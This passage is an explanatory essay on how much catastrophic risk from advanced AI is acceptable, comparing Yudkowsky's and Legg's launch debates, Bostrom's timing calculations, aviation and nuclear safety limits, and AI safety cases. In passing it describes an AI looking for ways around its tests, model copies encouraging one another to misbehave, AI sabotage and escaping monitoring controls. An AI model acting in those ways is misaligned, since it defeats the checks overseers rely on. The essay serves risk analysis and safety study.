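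The makers in this example launch an AI with a 6.5% or 7% chance of causing a disaster. Under the rule, they launch when the risk is lowest, but there is no limit on how high that risk can be. Yudkowsky thought people who refuse to make such comparisons could end up worse off. He imagined a choice between a fixed 20% risk and a plan with a 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk. The plan's overall risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, but some people would find it attractive because it might avoid the danger completely.

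In practice, nobody can estimate these risks to within half a point. A team that wants to launch can also easily persuade itself that another year of work would achieve little. If several teams use the rule, each will count the others' AIs among the dangers of waiting, so when one team speeds up, the others have a reason to do the same.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, recalls that he once had careful arguments for accepting the risk of proceeding without full knowledge. He later concluded that his early designs would have killed him, however good those arguments were, and that he should not proceed until he knew it was safe.

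### Legg's objection

Shane Legg replied in the comments that solving Friendliness first was itself risky, because researchers without a concrete AI design would probably miss important problems. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful group would finish too late to matter. Legg wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

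In an example with invented numbers, a careful team can build an AI with a 5% risk, but has only a 10% chance of finishing before its rivals, whose AI has a 90% risk. The total risk is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 90%, or 81.5%. If accepting a 40% risk in its own AI raises the team's chance of finishing first to 60%, the total falls to 60%. But if the rivals respond by working faster and the team's chance drops back to 10%, the total rises to 85%, above the original 81.5%.

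Yudkowsky answered that research on Friendliness is research on how to build AI, because engineers can't add Friendliness to a finished AI as a separate part. He added that the problem would be just as hard however close the rivals were. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that there is no point in winning the race with an AI that is no better than the others. Legg expected it to be easy to do better, because most researchers he talked to thought the whole idea of AI safety was nuts. He would prefer a machine that "will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly will.

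By the end, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Nesov agreed that people facing a 99.9% chance of doom should use a plan they knew had a 1% chance of success, but he insisted that they need grounds for the 1%, and that being unable to rule out success is not enough.

Legg's first objection has held up well. Much of the mathematical work on Friendliness concerned idealised agents that act on proofs, while companies later built neural networks that nobody knows how to describe in those terms. His second objection is harder to judge because it depends on how much a cautious developer's decisions affect everyone else's.

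### From near-certainty to a coin toss

By 2022 Yudkowsky no longer asked for provable alignment or certainty that an AI would not kill everyone. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", he said he would accept a powerful AI that could carry out a "pivotal" task, one that ends the danger from other AI projects, if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky set the lower bar because he despaired of the alternatives. He believed that AI built with existing methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so a 50% risk would be an improvement. The 2001 rule would also allow a 50% risk if the other dangers were that large. He does not think anyone should build superhuman AI now on these terms, because he doubts that current methods would get the risk anywhere near 50%.

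Others want to stop the race to build superintelligence before anyone sets an acceptable level of risk. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing it at least until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Hinton signed the statement. The surveys suggest that such a consensus is a long way off.

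Under this proposal, developers would have to convince other people before going ahead, whereas the 2001 rule lets a team impose a risk on everybody based on its own estimates. The statement does not specify how to measure consensus or what to do if other dangers grow during the ban. A ban that only careful countries obeyed could also leave development to careless ones. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the takeover risk overblown and worries more about centralised control of AI, according to TVW. Someone with that view might think a strictly enforced ban would add to the danger of centralised control.

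### The cost of waiting

Nick Bostrom argues in "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026) that delaying superintelligence does great harm because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something, and that these comparisons often omit this harm. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

His simplest calculation starts with people who have about 40 years left to live. Suppose superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, so that everybody had the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the AI has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years with it and 40 years without it. The AI gives them longer lives on average as long as *p* is below about 97%.

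This compares launching now with never launching, but launching later may be better than either. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved them and every life counts equally, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of killing everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Bostrom's fuller models also account for factors such as quality of life and people valuing distant years less. In many of them, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Safety researchers would then have a real system to study, which would also resolve Legg's complaint about working without a concrete design.

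The result depends heavily on the promised benefit. If superintelligence only doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 50%. Bostrom also deliberately counts only people who already exist. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", he counted everyone who might live in the future and calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. The two papers use different moral premises, and a survey of AI researchers can't settle which are right.

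The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but most people would have no say in whether a company launched a superintelligence.

### What aviation and nuclear power accept

Other dangerous industries operate without guarantees. Aviation regulators require that any failure of an airliner's systems that could destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable", which they usually interpret as less than one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from accident records:

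1. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so regulators set a limit of one such accident per ten million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, which leaves one in a billion for each.

No manufacturer can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by flying the aircraft. By the 3/*n* rule, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the records of individual parts. If three backup units each fail in one hour out of a thousand, and they fail independently, all three fail in the same hour one time in a billion. The calculation doesn't hold if the units share a power supply, because one fault there could disable all three.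 Regulators have no accepted way to put a probability on a programming mistake, so for software they require strict methods of development and testing instead of this calculation.

American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had about one severe core accident per 4,000 reactor-years, counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. The comparison is rough, because these reactors had different designs and regulators. Still, people can use this record to check the engineers' calculations and improve later reactors.

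If researchers' median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment were spread evenly over 25 years, the risk would be about 0.4% a year. That is around 40 times the nuclear benchmark, and the outcome would be far worse. But the nuclear figure comes from engineering analysis and operating experience, while the 10% is a median of opinions, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI is.

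Advanced AI has no comparable record. Developers replace their models every few months, and further training can change how a model behaves. Using several copies of a model as backups for one another gives little protection, because they share the same faults and, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, may encourage one another to misbehave. Unlike an aircraft part, an AI can also look for ways around its tests. Above all, engineers learn from crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI failure that killed everyone.

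### Safety cases

Engineers who can't rely on a long track record often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. They divide the main claim into smaller claims and give evidence for each. Critics can then challenge a specific step instead of a general assurance.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument for AI in "Safety Cases" (2024):

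- The AI is incapable of causing a catastrophe, even if it tried.
- The AI might be capable of it, but outside controls such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
- The AI could overcome the controls but is trustworthy enough not to.
- Other AIs that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

The first argument stops working as AIs become more capable, so developers must rely more on the others. A certificate from the Guaranteed Safe AI framework could support one step, but people would still have to justify the model of the world it relies on. Small doubts also add up. If a case depends on five independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 95%.

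A safety case can be worse than useless if the people writing it assume what they are supposed to prove. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who wrote the safety case had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft type in service for more than 30 years must be safe. AI developers who have already announced a release date could also be tempted to assume that their system is safe.

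In their own documents, developers claim that risks are low enough, not that they have been eliminated. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a highly capable model. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI itself judges what counts as sufficient.

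In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk as "very low, but not completely negligible". It argued partly that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and partly that the model lacked the ability to do such harm unnoticed. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall rating but disputed some of the reasoning.

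A rating in words reflects how little anyone can measure, and a made-up number such as 0.01% would be no better. But "very low" can't be used in the 2001 rule or compared with an aviation limit, and one reader may take it to mean one in a hundred while another takes it to mean one in a million. The rating also covered only one model and one kind of harm. An outside review is a real check, but METR could only advise, whereas an aviation regulator can refuse to let an aircraft fly. The United States has so far chosen a voluntary arrangement in which developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, according to TVW. American developers therefore still largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.
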